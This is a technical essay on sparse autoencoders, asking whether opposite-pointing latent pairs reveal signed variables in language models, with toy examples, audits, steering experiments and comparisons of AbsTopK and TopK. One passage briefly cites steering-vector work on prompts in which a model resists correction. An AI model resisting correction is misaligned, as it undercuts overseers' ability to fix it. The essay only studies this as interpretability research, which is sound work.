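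Ablating one of these latents would produce a squared error of 9, as large as if the variable had been lost altogether. Of that error, 6.75 would be perpendicular to the line along which the variable moves the activation vector. A large effect from ablating one latent is therefore not enough to show that the network uses that latent's direction.

In an autoencoder for GPT-2, adding an L1 penalty to TopK raised the share of the 50 most important latents with a close match in another training run from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. But agreement between runs doesn't guarantee that the axes are correct, because in the example with two evenly spread variables, every run with an L1 penalty could settle on the same diagonals.

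## Does an antipodal pair show that the network holds one signed variable?

An antipodal pair shows only that activation vectors spread out in both directions from the offset along some line. It doesn't show that the two directions are more and less of the same thing, or that the network uses the position on the line as a single number. At least five other explanations would account for the same pair. Telling them apart takes evidence from outside the dictionary, such as which texts activate each latent and how the model's behaviour changes when a researcher moves its activation vector along the line.

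### What the inference assumes

To conclude from a pair that the network holds a signed variable, one has to accept six premises:

1. Activation vectors vary along the pair's line on both sides of the offset.
2. The two sides measure one quantity, so more of one is less of the other.
3. The quantity has degrees, rather than a few separate values.
4. The quantity needs only one dimension.
5. The network uses this particular line, rather than some other line in the same subspace.
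6. The quantity has a neutral value that matters to the network and isn't just the middle of the data.

If both latents are regularly active, the pair supports the first premise. The other premises need separate evidence, because the training objective creates latents wherever the data extend from the offset, regardless of why they do. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points that formed a cross in the plane, and only four became active, one for each arm. Two signed variables would produce this cross if they were never both away from neutral at once, but so would four mutually exclusive categories.

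### Two unrelated features stored in opposite directions

Elhage and colleagues analysed the smallest case of superposition, a network that has to store two features in a single number. Each feature, x₁ or x₂, is 0 when absent and at most 1 when present. The network can give x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of −1, so that the stored number is h = x₁ − x₂. Two ReLU readouts then recover the features, max(h, 0) for x₁ and max(−h, 0) for x₂.

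Suppose the first feature is a legal citation and the second is a recipe.

| Citation | Recipe | Stored number h | Recovered citation | Recovered recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers both features exactly unless they occur together, as in the last row, where they cancel. A citation on its own lowers the recipe's pre-activation to −0.8, but ReLU turns this into the correct value, 0.

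Whether two features should share a dimension depends on how often they occur. Suppose they are independent, and each is present with probability p and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 when present. Storing them in opposite directions gives an average squared error of p²/3. Storing only one, and replacing the other with its average, gives p/3 − p²/4. At p = 5%, these errors are 0.0008 and 0.016, so sharing the dimension makes the error about 19 times smaller. Sharing remains better until p reaches 4/7, or about 57%.

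Antipodal pairs also appear in larger toy networks. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 400 features and only 30 dimensions to store them in, it stored two features per dimension, as antipodal pairs, over a wide range of sparsity levels. When features were rarer still, tighter arrangements replaced the pairs, such as pentagons, which fit five features into two dimensions.

High density doesn't rule out this explanation either. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* repeated the experiment with 40 features in 20 dimensions. When each feature was present 40% of the time, only 2% of the features still had a dimension to themselves.

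### Why the dictionary can't settle the matter

If the citation and the recipe are each present on 5% of tokens, h is exactly zero on about 90% of tokens, positive on just under 5% and negative on just under 5%. Suppose a second network stores the day's temperature relative to normal along the same direction. If this signed variable has the same distribution as h, and the activation vectors are otherwise the same, then every dictionary has the same loss on both networks, so the same dictionary is best for both. More training data or a better autoencoder wouldn't help tell the networks apart, because their activation vectors have the same distribution.

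*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* illustrates this with an experiment on artificial data containing eight pairs of mutually exclusive features, where the two features in each pair had opposite directions. An autoencoder with non-negative latents learned two latents for each pair, while one with signed latents, which can also be negative, learned one. The features were the same in both cases, so the difference in the number of latents came from whether the autoencoder allowed negative values.

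In a toy network, the researcher chooses the features and so knows which case applies. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that nobody can measure superposition exactly in a real model, because this would require knowing the features the model has learned.

The first difference to look for is in text that falls between the two extremes. Normal weather lies between unusually warm and unusually cold weather, so a report of a normal day should project near zero, and rewriting a report in small steps from warm to cold should move the projection gradually from one side to the other. The only text between a citation and a recipe is text that contains neither. A histogram of the projections is less useful, since a weakly present citation also gives a small value of h.

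The later layers offer another test. If they use h as one number, some quantity in them should change at a steady rate as h goes from positive to negative. With two separate features, the citation readout stays at zero for every negative h, and the recipe readout stays at zero for every positive h. A steady change is stronger evidence for a signed variable than a bend at zero is against one, because a network with a signed variable can also respond to just one side of it. For example, it might make "coat" more likely in cold weather without making it less likely in warm weather.

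Even a steady change isn't conclusive if it comes directly from the unembedding matrix. That matrix is linear, so apart from normalisation, it gives opposite outputs for the two sides of any direction.

Steering in both directions is even weaker evidence. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* steered the latents that matched two opposed features but responded to only one of them. The appropriate sign still selectively changed the output for the other feature. Steering a single latent in both directions can therefore control two unrelated features.

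### Two categories that exclude each other

The poles can have related meanings without being degrees of one quantity, as with French and German, which rarely appear in the same passage. Elhage and colleagues trained several toy networks to store two sets of two features in two dimensions, with at most one feature from each set present at a time. The networks stored the two features of each set in opposite directions. This loses no information, because opposite storage fails only when both features are present, which never happens here.

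In that case, two latents describe the network accurately, and the autoencoder hasn't split one variable into two. Dorrell shows that if each of several exclusive categories is absent at least half the time, separate latents for them are stable under the training objective, whatever the angles between their directions.

Exclusive categories should form an antipodal pair mainly when there are only two of them. Three directions can't all be opposite one another, and the most even arrangement gives each pair a cosine of −0.5. If French and German latents pointed in exactly opposite directions, it would be worth checking where the Spanish latent pointed.

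The distribution of values is more informative for an antipodal pair than for unrelated features. A clear-cut category should give a cluster of values on each side of neutral, with few in between. One can also move the activation vector from one pole to the other in small steps and record the log odds of French and German words, where a sudden switch suggests categories. Log odds are the best measure because probabilities follow an S-shaped curve even when the underlying quantity changes steadily.

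The distinction between categories and signed variables is not always sharp. For example, a network might store how strongly the evidence so far favours French over German. That quantity would be a signed variable, even though the languages are categories, because it has degrees and is zero when the evidence is balanced.

### Two points on a circle

Some features need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. The paper calls a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active at the same time. A circle is irreducible because no choice of axes splits it this way.

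They also explain why an autoencoder would use many latents for such a feature. Two latents could span the plane of the circle, but both would have to be active for almost every point on it. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so the dictionary is likely to learn many latents that point to different parts of the circle.

Some of those latents will be opposite each other. With twelve evenly spaced months, January and July have a cosine of −1. With seven evenly spaced days, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart and have a cosine of −0.901, just enough to pass a threshold of −0.9.

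These figures are for an offset at the centre of the circle. The offset is unlikely to be there, because weekdays are rarely mentioned and the offset represents ordinary text that doesn't mention them. A latent for Monday would then also need a component for weekdays in general. If this shared component made up half of each latent's squared length, the cosine between Monday and Thursday would be about 0.05.

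Circles are therefore a more plausible source of antipodal pairs for features that are present on nearly every token, such as position in the text. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work which found that GPT-2's learned position vectors form a helix, which looks like a circle from one end.

A circle can be recognised by checking the inputs on which both latents are inactive. These inputs are neutral if the variable is signed, but if the latents form an axis from January to July on a circle of months, they include April and October. If a second pair is at its strongest whenever the first is at zero, the two pairs probably describe a circle.

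Engels and colleagues measure something similar. They search for the direction and shift that put the largest share of a feature's active points in a narrow band around zero, and that share is the score. If two signed variables are never both nonzero, one of them must be zero on at least half the points, so the score would be at least 50%. Points spread evenly around a circle would score about 22% with the paper's band.

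An intervention can also test this by moving the model's activation from January to July along two different paths. The straight path passes through the centre of the circle, which corresponds to no month, while the path around the edge passes through the months in between. If the model's answers move through February, March and April only on the curved path, the pair is a diameter of a circle rather than a separate variable. Engels and colleagues' interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B support the view that these models use such circles for arithmetic with days and months.

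### An arbitrary axis through a dense subspace

A pair can also lie along a line that has no special role within a subspace that the network uses. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for dense latents.

The distribution of the data may not identify the right axes. If two independent variables are normally distributed with equal variance, any two perpendicular combinations of them are also independent. Engels and colleagues give the latitude and longitude of places as an example of a feature that splits into two independent parts. If they were distributed this way, axes running north-east and north-west would describe the data just as well.

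This alternative is hard to rule out because the pair would pass most of the other tests. Its values would vary continuously through zero, and moving along it would change the model's behaviour smoothly. The meanings at its poles might seem vague, but a real variable with no common name might seem vague too.

A better test compares the pair's line with other lines in the same subspace. Suppose the network uses latitude, and the pair's line runs north-east. Moving the activation vector one unit along that line changes latitude by 0.71, while moving it one unit due north changes latitude by 1. If researchers apply edits of the same length in different directions within the subspace and measure some behaviour, the behaviour should change most along the line that the network uses for it. They would need to choose the behaviour without looking at the pair, or they might pick one that happens to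 favour the pair's line.

Another check is to compare layers. Sun and colleagues found that the subspaces spanned by dense latents in Gemma 2 2B were similar from layer 10 to layer 22, although each layer has its own autoencoder. If individual pairs also kept the same axes across these layers, the axes would be less likely to be arbitrary. This evidence would be limited, since the same training objective could favour the same wrong axes in each autoencoder.

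### A pair that points along the offset

Some very dense latents in Sun and colleagues' autoencoders lie close to the direction of the offset. A pair along this line measures how much of one constant vector each activation vector contains. The pair's zero point may have no special role in the network's computation, because training sets the offset to whatever lowers the autoencoder's loss, such as the median of the data.

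Moving along this line would still change the model's behaviour smoothly, and in opposite ways, because normalisation divides the activation vector by its length.

This case differs in that everything else in the vector becomes weaker or stronger at once. Most of the effect should disappear when researchers hold the normalisation factor fixed, as it did for the pair linked to output entropy. That pair also shows that alignment with the offset doesn't rule out a signed variable, because a network can regulate its confidence through the length of the vector.

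Retraining the autoencoder with the offset fixed elsewhere on the line could test whether the neutral point is real. The boundary between the two latents would move with the offset, but any value at which the model's behaviour changes qualitatively would stay the same.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Values between the poles | Meanings of the poles | How later layers use the line | Effect of small steps through neutral |
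|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signed variable | Continuous | Opposite | As one number | Behaviour changes steadily |
| Unrelated features | Continuous or clustered | Unrelated | Each side separately | One effect fades out and a different one begins |
| Exclusive categories | Clustered, with gaps | Alternatives | Together or separately | Behaviour switches |
| Circle | Continuous, but zero isn't neutral | Opposite points in a cycle | Together with a second line | The vector passes through a state that no real input produces |
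| Arbitrary axis | Continuous | Vague or mixed | Mainly through other lines | Behaviour changes steadily, but more along another line |
| Offset direction | Continuous | No clear topic | Through the vector's length | Everything else grows or shrinks together |

No single column distinguishes a signed variable from all five alternatives. For example, smooth steering could also come from an arbitrary axis, and opposite meanings could also come from a circle.

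### A blinded audit of meanings

A reader who expects two sets of texts to be opposed can easily see an opposition between them. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* describes a signed latent in Pythia-1B that is positive in text about the education campaign group Parent Revolution and negative in boilerplate about media companies owned by Rupert Murdoch. With some effort, a reader could describe this as a contrast. The paper warns that such examples were hand-picked and reports a blinded audit as a better test.

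The audit sampled 150 signed latents that were active on both sides, from three places in the middle of Pythia-1B and three in the middle of SmolLM3-3B. Two language models acted as judges. For each side of a latent, they received 12 short passages, eight from the strongest activations and four chosen at random, with the activating token highlighted but no labels or activation values. The judges worked independently and received the sides in random order. They first described each side, then classified the two sides as opposed, in the same domain but not opposed, unrelated, or indeterminate.

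There were several controls:

- 30 near-antipodal pairs from ordinary Gated autoencoders, whose latents can't be negative
- 30 signed latents from AbsTopK, an autoencoder that keeps the latents with the largest absolute values
- 30 random pairings of sides from different latents
- 12 items in which both sets of passages came from the same side of one latent
- 10 items with known answers

The judges found opposition in only 2 of the 135 signed latents with a consensus judgement (1.5%) and in none of the random pairings. They judged the two sides to be unrelated in 64% of the signed latents, 65% of the random pairings, 59% of the AbsTopK latents and 63% of the near-antipodal Gated pairs. One of the few latents judged to have opposing sides separated concrete, countable nouns from abstract plural ones.

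The result for signed latents has limited relevance to antipodal pairs, because a signed latent can combine features that the network doesn't store in opposite directions. The paper calculates the resulting error for two mutually exclusive, equally important features whose directions have cosine c, where c is zero or negative. The best single line for both misses a share (1 + c)/2 of their squared length, which is zero for exact opposites, a quarter when c is −0.5, and half when the directions are perpendicular. An autoencoder with too few latents may combine two features despite some error, and the two sides of the latent will then have unrelated meanings even though the network doesn't store the features on one line.

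The 30 Gated pairs are more relevant, and they looked no more related than random pairings. This suggests that near-opposite directions are poor evidence of opposite meanings, but the test was not very sensitive. The judges labeled passages from the same side of one latent as related in only 75% of cases, and both judges could at least partly interpret both sides of only 36% of the signed latents. If a truly related pair has a 75% chance of not being labeled "unrelated", and a random pairing has a 35% chance, then the result for these 30 pairs is consistent with anywhere from none to almost half of such pairs being truly related.

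Short passages also make some variables easier to identify than others. Twelve excerpts, each with at most 31 tokens on either side of the highlighted one, can reveal a topic or a type of word, but they are unlikely to reveal how far a token is from the start of a long document or which of an article's two subjects is being discussed.

### Pushing the model in both directions

The second study tested whether the two sides of a latent have opposite effects. For each of 146 of the signed latents, the researchers took 12 contexts in which the latent was active and set it to seven values, from strongly negative to strongly positive. They set each value by adding a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the activation vector, leaving everything else unchanged. They then measured how the log-probability of every next token changed.

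Their sign-consistency score is the negative of the correlation, across the vocabulary, between the shifts at the most positive and most negative settings. It is 1 if every shift reverses and −1 if both settings produce the same pattern. When the shifts at the two settings are equally large overall, a score of r means that a share (1 + r)/2 of their squared size reverses. The last column of the table gives this share.

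| What the researchers moved | Sign-consistency score | Approximate share that reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Signed latents, Pythia-1B | 0.92 to 0.97 | 96% to 98% |
| Signed latents, SmolLM3-3B | 0.52 to 0.80 | 76% to 90% |
| AbsTopK signed latents | 0.83 to 0.99 | 92% to 99% |
| Random directions | −0.35 to −0.49 | 33% to 26% |
| Near-antipodal Gated pairs | −0.38 to −0.71 | 31% to 15% |

For the signed latents, the effect also grew consistently from one setting to the next. The Gated pairs did no better than random directions. Pushing the two latents in opposition mostly changed the model's predictions in the same way. The paper concludes that such a pair doesn't implement one axis, but a single signed latent does.

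That conclusion can't apply to an exact antipodal pair. Raising latent A by 3 adds 3d to the activation vector, and raising latent B by 3 adds −3d. Changing a single signed latent with direction d from 0 to 3 or −3 has the same two effects. The language model receives only the edited vector, so its response can't depend on whether the autoencoder uses one signed latent or an antipodal pair.

The low scores must therefore have another cause. The pairs may not have been close to opposite, since the paper matched latents by cosine but gives no minimum, and the best available match for a latent may be far from its opposite. The sizes of the edits may also have differed between the two latents. Or the model may respond weakly to edits in these directions. This could explain the low scores, since random directions scored below zero even though their two edits were exact opposites. Only this last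 explanation would count directly against these pairs being signed variables. Reporting each pair's cosine beside its score would help separate the three explanations.

High scores for signed latents don't show that the network holds signed variables either. In the toy example with citations and recipes, suppose h starts at 0.6 and the researcher moves it to 0.9 in one edit and from 0.6 to −0.9 in another. The first edit raises the citation readout by 0.3. The second lowers it by 0.6 and raises the recipe readout by 0.9. If each readout affects its own small group of words, the score is about 0.55, although the features are unrelated. If h started at 0, the score would be about zero. A true signed variable that affects both groups in opposite ways would score 1 from either starting point, so the test would be more informative in neutral contexts. The study used contexts in which the latents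 were already active.

Together, the two studies also show that two-way control implies little about meaning. The same group of signed latents had an average score of 0.83, but the judges found a nameable opposition in only 1.5% of them.

These results are a good reason not to infer a signed variable from cosine alone, at least for typical latents in small models. They are much weaker evidence against particular dense pairs that other evidence supports. Sun and colleagues note that latents like those in the entropy pair are hard to interpret from the tokens that activate them, so that pair would probably have failed the audit. Yet changing the activation vector along the pair's line has a large, measured effect on the model's confidence.

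## Can a network hold a signed variable without an antipodal pair?

Yes, a network can hold a signed variable even if the dictionary has no antipodal pair for it. The pair can be missing because one latent covers the variable's whole range, because the dictionary has no latent for one pole, or because the latents combine the variable with other features and so tilt away from its axis. A missing pair is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the variable. The few studies that start from a property known from labelled data usually find that it corresponds to many latents rather than two.

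### One latent for the whole range

Under the median rule, one latent is enough for a signed variable when at least half of the training data are at one end of its range. Suppose an autoencoder is trained on customer reviews, and 60% of them have the most favourable value. The offset moves to that value, and a single latent measures how far each review falls short of it. Neutral reviews activate the latent moderately and hostile ones strongly.

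No latent in this dictionary is active on praise. The evidence for a signed variable is in the weaker activations, which should fall steadily from hostile reviews through neutral ones to mild praise. A researcher who looked only at the strongest activations would conclude that the network has a one-sided feature for complaints.

### A pole that never earns a latent

A pole can also be too weak or too rare to get its own latent. With an L1 penalty, a latent that represents a data point at distance D from the offset lowers that point's loss by (D − λ)². Suppose λ is 0.5, favourable text makes up 5% of tokens and lies 3 units from the offset, and unfavourable text makes up 0.1% and lies 2 units away. A latent for the favourable pole lowers the average loss by 0.31, and one for the unfavourable pole lowers it by 0.002. In a dictionary of limited size, latents for many other features would lower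 the loss more than one for the unfavourable pole.

Rarity wouldn't matter if the dictionary could have unlimited latents. Dorrell shows that an extra latent can lower the loss whenever even one data point has a residual longer than λ. Weakness matters at any dictionary size, because data within λ of the offset activate no latents. JumpReLU thresholds have a similar effect. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) used a Gemma Scope autoencoder whose thresholds range from 1.12 to 9.86.

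How rare a pole is depends on the training text. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* studied the refusal direction of a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. This direction separates requests the model refuses from those it answers. Autoencoders trained on web text couldn't reconstruct it from a few interpretable latents, while one trained on chat data did better. The language model was the same in both cases, so the missing latents were due to the autoencoder's training data.

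### One latent per ray

A wide dictionary can lose a pair even when both poles are strong and common. Suppose a data point lies at (3, 4) from the offset. Two latents along the axes need a total activation of 3 + 4 = 7, but one latent pointing at the data point needs only 5. Dorrell concludes that if the dictionary is large enough, the lowest loss requires at most one active latent per data point. Data points can share a latent if they lie on the same ray, a half-line from the offset. The smallest dictionary that reaches the lowest loss therefore has one latent for each ray with data more than λ from the offset.

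With a small penalty, the best offset is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. In Dorrell's cross-shaped dataset, this is the centre of the cross. The data lie on four rays from there, forming two opposed pairs, which explains why only four of the 30 latents became active.

A signed variable that always occurs with something else can be represented without an antipodal pair. Suppose sentiment appears only in reviews of restaurants, films and hotels, and the offset represents neutral text on other subjects. Each topic has its own direction, perpendicular to the others and to the sentiment axis. If every review is either favourable or unfavourable, with a fixed strength, there are six rays, one for each combination of topic and sentiment, and so six latents, none of which has an exact opposite.

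Suppose sentiment makes up a share q of each latent's squared length. Then the latents for good restaurants and bad restaurants have a cosine of 1 − 2q, and those for good restaurants and bad films have a cosine of −q.

| Sentiment's share | Good and bad restaurants | Good restaurants and bad films |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.5 |
| 80% | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| 95% | −0.9 | −0.95 |

A latent's most opposed partner always comes from a different topic, so a search by cosine would match good restaurants with bad films or bad hotels. A researcher reading the labels might see no connection.

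Five latents could represent the same data, one for each topic and an antipodal pair for sentiment. At a share of 50%, a review of strength 1 on both axes would activate two of these latents with a total activation of 2, while a combined latent needs only 1.41. Combined latents reduce the total activation but take up more of the dictionary. With 50 topics, the dictionary would need 100 combined latents, compared with 52 separate ones. A narrow dictionary may therefore contain a sentiment pair that a wider one, trained on the same network, replaces with many combined latents. If sentiment also varied in strength within each topic, every ratio of sentiment to topic would be a separate ray.

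Dictionaries for language models seem far from that last extreme. If many latents covered one feature in small steps, they would have close neighbours. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) measured each latent's highest decoder cosine with any other in Gemma Scope autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The cosines were well above chance, but few were extremely high. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour above 0.97, and in the one dictionary the paper examined closely, those neighbours were never active in over 250 million tokens. This doesn't rule out the coarser split by topic, since the closest neighbours in the example at a 50% share have a cosine of only 0.5.

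### Known variables in Othello

Networks trained on Othello games provide a test because the board is known at every move. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that adding a square's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to such a network's activations changes which moves it predicts. The network seems to hold only one linear copy of this information. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) removed the directions used by a probe (a classifier trained on labelled activations), and accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance, even after the probe was retrained. Ownership of a filled square is closer to a two-way category than a graded quantity, but we would still expect a latent for each owner.

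Probes could identify 180 combinations of square and state, but an autoencoder with 1,024 latents had a latent that classified well (AUC above 0.9) for only 9 of them, and all 9 distinguished empty squares from filled ones. Using an earlier layer and separate encoder and decoder weights raised the number to 33. One of the other latents was active when five neighbouring squares were all white. The ray result predicts latents like this if runs of one colour are common in the games.

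The failure isn't universal. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) trained dictionaries on the outputs of individual parts of an Othello network and found latents for "own piece" on one square and "opponent's piece" on another. This doesn't show whether "own piece" and "opponent's piece" latents for the same square point in opposite directions.

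In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) recover the state of a game board with a method that allows a variable to be split across several latents. They link a latent to a property, such as a knight on f3, if the property holds at least 95% of the time when the latent is active. They then predict the property whenever any linked latent is active, so each latent can miss most cases as long as others cover them.

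### Twenty pairs of antonyms

A more direct approach is to find latents with opposite meanings and measure the angle between them. Researchers searched the published labels of Gemma Scope latents for Gemma 2 2B and chose 20 pairs of opposite concepts at layer 10 and again at layer 20. When several latents matched a concept, they compared every combination. They calculated cosines between encoder directions and between decoder directions, and used 20 random pairs of latents as a baseline.

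The antonyms' average cosine was close to the random average in both layers, for both encoders and decoders, with a few outliers. As a check on the method, the cosine between each latent's encoder direction and its own decoder direction was also measured. It averaged 0.72 to 0.76, so the near-zero result for antonyms wasn't due to a general lack of structure.

The ten most opposed pairs of decoder directions in the whole dictionary had cosines from −0.92 to −0.99 at layer 10 and from −0.96 to −0.99 at layer 20, but the labels within each pair were largely unrelated. One pair with a cosine of −0.96 had the labels "sports-related injuries" and "celestial bodies". The most opposed pair at layer 20 included a latent for the beginning of a text, so it may resemble the pair along the first principal component.

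A small experiment steered the "happy" and "sad" latents at layer 20 while the model answered "How are you?". Subtracting "happy" made 2 of 20 replies sad, adding "sad" made 8 sad, and doing both made 12 sad. If the two latents pointed in opposite directions along one line, subtracting "happy" should have worked about as well as adding "sad", given equal strengths.

These results are good evidence that latents with opposite labels rarely form antipodal pairs. They are much weaker evidence that the network has no sentiment axis, because content that two antonyms share, such as temperature for "hot" and "cold", can raise their cosine to zero, the same as for unrelated latents. Pairs of related words that aren't opposites would make a better baseline. A lower cosine for "hot" and "cold" than for "hot" and "weather" would suggest a shared axis.

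### Why opposite words can have directions that aren't opposite

Antonyms tend to occur in the same sentences and raise the same follow-up questions, so a model can benefit from representing much of their content in the same way. The same can be true of more abstract opposites. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted separate directions for "is true" and "is false" in 16 language models. The cosines between the two directions, averaged across the models, were well above −1, and they were further from −1 for the more accurate of two probes.

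If every statement were either true or false, a linear classifier for "false" would be the classifier for "true" with its sign reversed. The paper also includes statements that are neither, so the directions of the two classifiers need not be opposite. True and false statements may share something that the third group lacks, such as being about facts the model has learned. A dictionary that represented this perfectly could have one latent for truth and one for falsehood, at an angle well short of 180 degrees.

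### Starting from a labelled direction

The best test would take a direction known from labelled data and look for the nearest latents on both sides, but most comparisons cover only one side. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) selected latents close to the refusal direction. Its refusal latents had a cosine of about 0.23 with that direction, and a latent at that angle accounts for only about 5% of the direction's squared length. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) ranked latents by how much more often they were active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. It kept only those with positive scores, which would have excluded latents for the opposite pole.

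*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared refusals with wrong answers and searched for latents associated with each. For refusals, it found several latents for polite and apologetic language, including one for the standard opening words of a refusal, which carried the causal effect. It found no counterpart for wrong answers among all 32,768 latents, only latents for topics, phrasing and formatting. The labels are opposed but the network's variables probably aren't, since there are far more ways to be wrong than to refuse.

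Mayne and colleagues come closest to the full test. For seven behaviours, they compared prompts ending in an answer that showed the behaviour with prompts ending in one that didn't. The average difference between the activation vectors is a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to encourage the behaviour. For each behaviour, 44 to 58 of the 100 latents whose activity differed most were more active on the prompts whose answer didn't show it, so each steering vector involved dozens of latents on both sides. This roughly even split doesn't show that the two groups represent opposite poles, because random differences would also be negative about half the time.

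Two latents that point in nearly opposite directions may not represent opposite behaviors. In one example, latent 14004 was strongly active on prompts in which the model resisted correction, and latent 3517 pointed in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.82). But 3517 was rarely active whether the model resisted or accepted correction, so it didn't represent willingness to be corrected.

They also found that passing a steering vector through the encoder gives meaningless results. The most active latent took the value 95 for the steering vector and 89 for a vector of zeros, because the encoder's constants outweighed the input. The encoder also sets any negative component to zero.

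No published study seems to have carried out the full test for a graded variable such as sentiment. It could avoid both problems by using real texts, labelled from very negative to very positive on several topics. If v is the direction fitted to the labels, each reconstruction has a projection on v that divides exactly among the latents:

v·x̂ = v·b_dec + f_1 (v·d_1) + f_2 (v·d_2) + … + f_M (v·d_M)

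Plotting each latent's term against the labels would show how the dictionary represents the variable.

| Pattern in the terms | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| One latent on each side of neutral, with opposite directions | An antipodal pair |
| One latent that changes across the whole range | The offset is at one end |
| Latents on one side only, with the other side left in the residual | One pole has no latent |
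| Many latents, each active on only some topics | The variable is split across contexts |

The choice of v matters. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), which traces a truth direction to individual latents, rejects logistic regression for finding that direction because the latents the classifier appeared to rely on changed with the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights), even though training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%. The paper instead regresses the activation vectors on whether each statement is true and whether it contains a negation, which requires no such setting. For sentiment, one could repeat the test with directions from several methods and steer the model along each, since a direction can predict labels well without affecting what the model does.

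## What changes when latents are allowed to be negative?

A latent that can take negative values can represent a signed variable on its own, so the autoencoder no longer needs an antipodal pair. Autoencoders with signed latents often reconstruct activation vectors as well as wider autoencoders with non-negative latents. Most of that advantage seems to come from keeping more latents in use rather than from signed variables in the network. Signed latents reintroduce the sign-flip ambiguity, and their positive and negative values usually have unrelated meanings.

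### One variable, one latent

For a variable x on a line, a signed latent can take the value x − b, where b is the offset. Its absolute value equals the total activation of an antipodal pair measured from b, so the best offset is still the median under a small L1 penalty and the most common value under an L0 penalty. A signed latent always takes up one place in the dictionary and has the same sparsity penalty as the better of the two non-negative options, one latent or a pair.

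In the earlier examples, a signed latent's average absolute activation is 1.2 for the variable spread evenly from −2 to 2, the same as for a pair. For the variable that is 0 in 60% of cases, it is 1.0, the same as for a single non-negative latent.

As with a pair, the sign shows only which side of the offset a value lies on, and the offset may not be the variable's neutral point. A signed latent is also active on more tokens than either latent in the pair it replaces. The two position latents that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small were active on about 40% and 35% of tokens. If they lie along one line, a signed latent replacing them would be active on about 75%.

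### AbsTopK

TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations. AbsTopK (Zhu et al., ICLR 2026) keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. The table shows the difference for four latents with k = 2.

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | 0.2 | −3 | 4 | 0.9 |
| TopK | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.9 |
| AbsTopK | 0 | −3 | 4 | 0 |

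If the decoder directions are perpendicular and the pre-activations are the activation vector's true components along them, TopK leaves a squared error of 9.04 and AbsTopK leaves 0.85. But TopK could match AbsTopK's error if it had a fifth latent pointing in the opposite direction to latent 2. That latent would have a pre-activation of 3, so TopK would keep it instead of latent 4.

A TopK autoencoder with twice as many latents can reproduce any AbsTopK autoencoder exactly. For each signed latent, it needs one latent with the same encoder direction, encoder bias and decoder direction, and another with the signs of all three reversed. Their pre-activations are u and −u, and the larger of these is |u|, so TopK selects one latent from each pair that corresponds to a latent AbsTopK selects. A fair test of whether signed latents do more than add directions would therefore compare AbsTopK with a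 TopK autoencoder of twice the width.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate their method with a latent that is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. This example shows that such latents exist, but not how common they are or what this one measures. If it represents gender, it should also separate "uncle" from "aunt" and stay near zero on "person".

### What the AbsTopK comparisons leave open

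Zhu and colleagues trained TopK, JumpReLU and AbsTopK autoencoders on two layers each of Pythia-70M, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Every dictionary had 16 times as many latents as the activation vector had entries, and k was about a tenth of the vector's length. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most of the sparsity levels they tested. Replacing the activation vectors with AbsTopK's reconstructions also harmed the models' predictions the least.

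They then scored the autoencoders on six tests from SAEBench, a standard set of evaluations. Across the eight layers, AbsTopK had the highest score in 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied for the highest in one and scored lower than another method in seven. In sparse probing, which predicts a labelled property from a few latents, AbsTopK was best at six of the eight layers. Its probing score at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B was 0.76, compared with 0.71 for TopK, but at layer 20 of Qwen3-4B it scored 0.81 and TopK scored 0.84.

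The wins were most consistent on two tests that ablate latents. One of them, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned to use a misleading cue, such as a person's gender when predicting their profession, and measures how much ablating selected latents reduces that reliance. AbsTopK was best at all eight layers. But *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* avoids both tests because a 2026 audit questioned their reliability. Signed latents may also have a built-in advantage on these tests, since ablating one removes both sides of an axis, which would take two ablations in a non-negative autoencoder.

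In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues steered models to resist harmful requests. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, steering with AbsTopK raised the score on the HarmBench safety test from 17.0 to 81.3. TopK reached 78.2, and a steering vector computed from labelled examples reached 80.6. In the other three settings, the vector computed from labelled examples scored 0.3 to 1.0 points higher than AbsTopK.

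None of these comparisons separates the benefit of representing signed variables from the benefit of having more directions. At the same width and k, AbsTopK can choose from twice as many directions as TopK. The JumpReLU results are an even weaker baseline in the reconstruction tests, because Zhu and colleagues varied the sparsity of those autoencoders by adjusting their thresholds by hand.

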